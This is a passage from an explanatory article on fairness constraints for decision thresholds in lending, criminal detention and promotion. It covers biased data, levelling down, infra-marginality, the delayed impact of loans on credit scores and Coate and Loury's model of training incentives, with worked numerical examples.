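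In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) analyse errors of this kind. They show that a firm that maximises its payoff on such data, with no fairness target, sets the disadvantaged group's threshold too high and loses money as a result. They also show that a firm using the biased data to set its thresholds would still meet a target of equal selection rates or equal true positive rates, but not one of equal false positive rates.

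The bank in the first example shows why. Suppose its records wrongly list a quarter of the good borrowers in the disadvantaged group as defaulters, regardless of their scores:

| Disadvantaged group | True figure | Figure in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 30 / 100 = 30% | 30 / 100 = 30% |
| True positive rate | 24 / 40 = 60% | 18 / 30 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 6 / 60 = 10% | 12 / 70 = 17% |

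The selection rate doesn't depend on outcomes. The true positive rate stays the same because the 30 borrowers still listed as good are a representative sample of the original 40. But the recorded defaulters now include ten good borrowers, six of whom the bank approved, so the measured false positive rate is too high. A bank that tried to equalise false positive rates would therefore be too strict with the disadvantaged group.

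Liao and Naghizadeh support their analysis with experiments on FICO scores, the Adult data and German credit data. They also find that a fairness constraint can increase a firm's payoff when the data are biased, because it lowers a threshold that was too high.

But a target of equal selection rates, or of a ratio of 0.8 between them, corrects the error by the right amount only by luck. In the example with the managers, the right t0 is 0.40, while the target might require 0.30 or 0.45. The bias may instead inflate the advantaged group's scores. If managers gave good reviews to a tenth of the advantaged employees who didn't deserve them, a true chance of 50% would appear as 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55. The company should then raise t1 to 0.55 and leave t0 unchanged.

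To measure the bias in the reviews, the company needs outside evidence, such as work samples that assessors grade without knowing who produced them. It may also be able to predict a different, less biased outcome. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor drug offences, and that many researchers therefore predict arrests for violent crime, which seem less prone to this bias.

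Sometimes the records are accurate but reflect an unfair world. Many women in the Adult data may have earned less because of discrimination, but they did earn less, so a lower threshold doesn't make a model's predictions of their incomes more accurate. The argument from biased records works best for reviews, grades and arrests, which depend on someone's opinion or attention. It is weaker for loan defaults, which are harder to record wrongly.

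### Levelling down

Mittelstadt and colleagues object to the "levelling down" that Fairlearn's guide warns about, in which the advantaged group loses and nobody else gains.

One example is a system for predicting lung cancer that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital can lower the risk threshold for Black patients and find more of their cancers, but this also leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point, there would be too many unnecessary scans to justify lowering the threshold further. If a gap remains, the hospital could still close it by raising the threshold for white patients, but the system would then miss more cancers in white patients without finding any more in Black patients.

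Software that equalises a rate across groups while minimising errors often improves the rate for one group and worsens it for the other, because it changes borderline decisions in both. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this when they ran Fairlearn's introductory example on the Adult data, using deeper decision trees than the original. It happened whether they equalised selection rates, true positive rates or true negative rates.

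They propose a *minimum rate constraint* instead, which sets a floor for every group, such as a selection rate of at least 20%. Lowering one group's rate never helps meet it. On the Adult data, they raised women's selection rate to the men's level without changing any decision about men. Overall accuracy fell more than it did with the ordinary method of equalizing rates, but men's accuracy stayed the same. A milder version raised women's rate only as far as the ordinary method would have. It was more accurate than that method but left a gap between men's and women's rates. These results come from the training data, so new data would give somewhat different figures.

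One-sided lowering is a constraint of this kind, with the floor at 0.8 × r1. Every advantaged applicant who would have got a loan still gets one, so the levelling-down objection doesn't apply. This holds only if the lender can make the additional loans. If it can fund only 600 loans, as in the earlier example, about 67 advantaged applicants who would have got one are turned down.

Even then, the loss serves a purpose, because each refusal makes room for somebody else. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that sharing scarce goods more fairly can require such losses. But when the number of places is fixed, the equal-treatment objection returns in a stronger form, because applicants with a score of 0.70 lose loans to applicants with 0.45. An institution can avoid this by adding capacity, such as more interview slots. The classifier has no information about how many places exist, so its developers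 have to find out.

When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city levelled down by closing them all. But levelling down can occasionally serve a useful purpose. Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences during a legal dispute over same-sex marriage, and gay and lesbian residents understood this as support for their cause. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer might likewise hold back a model's performance for one group to force improvements for another. They add that when software levels down by default, it is not part of such a plan.

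### Equal rates and unequal risks

Corbett-Davies and Goel object to equal selection rates because a selection rate doesn't show how risk is distributed within a group. They think fairness depends on how an institution treats applicants at the margin, those it only just accepts. In the worked example, approving 40% of each group requires a cutoff score of 0.70 for advantaged applicants and 0.35 for disadvantaged ones. Averages over everyone above a threshold are a poor guide to the standard the threshold sets, a problem economists call *infra-marginality*.

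In the Broward County data, the police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Suppose that society is willing to detain four people to prevent one additional violent crime, so the court should detain anyone with a risk above 25%. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that the best way to equalise detention rates would use thresholds of about 16% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (Their text assigns these figures to the opposite groups, but that contradicts both the base rates and their own argument.)

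A white defendant with a 20% risk would then go to jail, although society would prefer to release that person. A Black defendant with a 28% risk would go free. Since most victims of violent crime know the offender, the additional victims would mostly come from the released defendants' own communities. Both groups could therefore be worse off than with a single threshold of 25%.

This conclusion assumes that a given mistake does the same harm whoever it affects. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different thresholds may be right if, for example, detaining a Black defendant does more social damage than detaining a white one. They also mention that different lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth over time, and that all students may benefit from a diverse student body. But these are reasons to base thresholds on their harms and benefits, which would produce equal rates,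 or a ratio of 0.8, only by coincidence.

A single threshold is also only as fair as the scores it uses. Suppose that half of the applicants from a poor district have a 70% chance of repaying and the other half have a 20% chance. A bank that looks only at the postcode scores them all at 45% and refuses them. The scores are calibrated and everyone faces the same threshold, but the bank has turned away every applicant in the district who was likely to repay. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this strategy to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. A calibration check would not detect the problem, but a low disparate impact ratio would give an auditor a reason to investigate.

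Corbett-Davies and Goel also challenge the claim that equalising error rates pushes institutions to collect better data on badly served groups. Their model for Broward County had a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants, although it ranked them by risk slightly better than it ranked white defendants. When they removed information about Black defendants, that group's false positive rate fell. It matched the rate for white defendants when the model ranked Black defendants barely better than chance. A court that aimed only for equal false positive rates could therefore succeed by making its predictions worse.

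### When a loan harms the borrower

The arguments for lower thresholds mostly assume that approval is good for the person who gets it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what happens when a loan changes the borrower's credit score. In their simulation, repaying a loan raises the score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For someone with a probability p of repaying,

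expected change = 75p − 150(1 − p)

This is positive if p is above 2/3. A borrower with a 90% chance of repaying gains 52.5 points on average, while one with a 45% chance loses about 49.

Applying these numbers to the 1,000 disadvantaged applicants in the worked example gives the following results:

| Disparate impact ratio | Disadvantaged applicants approved | Average change across the whole group |
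|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | +6.0 points |
| 0.8 | 320 | +0.2 points |
| 1 | 400 | −5.6 points |

At a ratio of 0.8, defaults among the additional borrowers cancel nearly all of the group's gains. At a ratio of 1, the group's average credit score falls.

In general, a group's average score rises as the bank approves more people, peaks when the bank reaches borrowers who no longer gain from a loan on average, and then falls. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank takes a bigger risk than the borrower, so its break-even point is higher. Under that assumption, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score. For example, a bank that loses four times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one needs an 80% chance of repayment. It refuses people with a chance between 67% and 80%, who would benefit from a loan, so a lower threshold can help. Equal selection rates are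 more likely to cause harm when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then loses less money by approving many more of its members than by refusing people from the large group.

Liu and colleagues tested the model on the Black and white borrowers in the 2003 FICO data. When a bad loan cost the bank four times what a good one earned, equal selection rates lowered the Black group's average score. Equal true positive rates did not lower it, and affected the group about as much as maximising profit did. When a bad loan cost ten times as much, neither target did any harm, because the bank lent more cautiously to everyone. In theory, though, equal true positive rates can lead the bank to approve fewer disadvantaged people than it would without any target.

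The harm is probably overstated, because defaults in the FICO data include falling behind on any account, not just on the new loan. Liu and colleagues also chose the 75 and 150 points for the simulation rather than measuring them. The model covers only one round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged, but someone who can't get a loan may miss the chance to build a credit history.

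The case for a lower threshold is stronger if the bank's scores underestimate the disadvantaged group's chance of repaying. When a person with a score of 0.45 actually has a 70% chance of repaying, the loan brings an average gain of 7.5 points instead of a loss of 49. Liu and colleagues also suggest a more direct approach, in which the bank limits how much profit it will give up and then chooses the threshold that raises the group's average score the most. This approach requires a good estimate of how loans affect borrowers, while setting thresholds to meet a ratio of 0.8 does not.

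### Do lower standards discourage people from gaining skills?

People may also change their behaviour in response to a threshold. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) models workers who decide whether to train for a better job. Employers see each worker's group and an imperfect test result, but not whether the worker has trained. The two groups are identical at the start. If employers expect fewer trained workers in one group, they require better test results from that group. Training then does less to improve its members' chances of getting the better job, so fewer of them train, and the employers' low expectations come true.

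The incentive to train depends on how much it improves a worker's chance of promotion:

incentive = value of promotion × (chance if trained − chance if untrained)

If the standard is so high that nobody passes, or so low that everybody does, training makes no difference. The incentive to train is strongest somewhere in between. Lowering a very high standard therefore encourages training, while lowering a moderate one can discourage it.

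One version of the model uses a test with three results: pass, unclear and fail. Suppose that trained workers pass 70% of the time and otherwise get an unclear result, while untrained workers get an unclear result 20% of the time and otherwise fail. Employers promote everyone who passes, and they give advantaged workers with unclear results the benefit of the doubt. Training raises an advantaged worker's chance of promotion from 20% to 100%, and a disadvantaged worker's from 0% to 70%. With a promotion worth 0.9 and training costs spread evenly from 0 to 1, 72% of advantaged workers and 63% of disadvantaged workers train. (These numbers are invented but meet the model's conditions if promoting an untrained worker loses three times what promoting a trained one gains.)

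Now suppose a regulator requires equal promotion rates, and the disadvantaged group is 5% of the workforce. Employers find it cheapest to promote more people from this small group, including 24% of those who fail the test. Training then raises a disadvantaged worker's chance of promotion by only about 61 percentage points, so the share who train drops to 55%. Employers have to promote even more people who failed, which further weakens the incentive to train, until the share who train settles at 28%. Promotion rates are equal, but the skills gap is much wider than before, and the regulator can't withdraw the rule without losing the gains in promotions.

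Coate and Loury call this a "patronizing equilibrium". They also show that under other conditions the same policy permanently removes the stereotype, and the regulator can then withdraw the policy. As a rough guide, this happens if the test reveals little about who has trained, or if the average worker would find training a poor investment even with the strongest incentives. If the groups start with unequal schooling and standards are already fairly low, even a modest preference can widen the skills gap. Coate and Loury think rewarding workers directly for advancing would be more reliable than requiring employers to promote them.

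Coate and Loury's model assumes that workers know the standard and respond to it, that employers' beliefs match their experience, and that wages don't change. Loan applicants rarely know a bank's threshold, so the effect on them is probably weaker than for a well-known exam. In the model, a single standard for both groups would also solve the problem. Coate and Loury ruled this out because a regulator can't see everything an employer knows about a worker. This is less of an obstacle when software makes the decision, because the software can record every score and threshold.

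Other work is more encouraging. Liu and colleagues describe a 2018 model by Lily Hu and Yiling Chen in which equal selection rates in a temporary job market lead to lasting equality in the permanent one. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) ran experiments in which people played firms and workers. They created discrimination against one group, then gave firms a subsidy for hiring from it. The subsidies practically eliminated the discrimination, and their size and duration made little difference. A subsidy makes hiring from a group more attractive without fixing the rate, so the result may not apply to a required ratio. Real workers also need years to gain skills, while participants in an experiment can respond within minutes.
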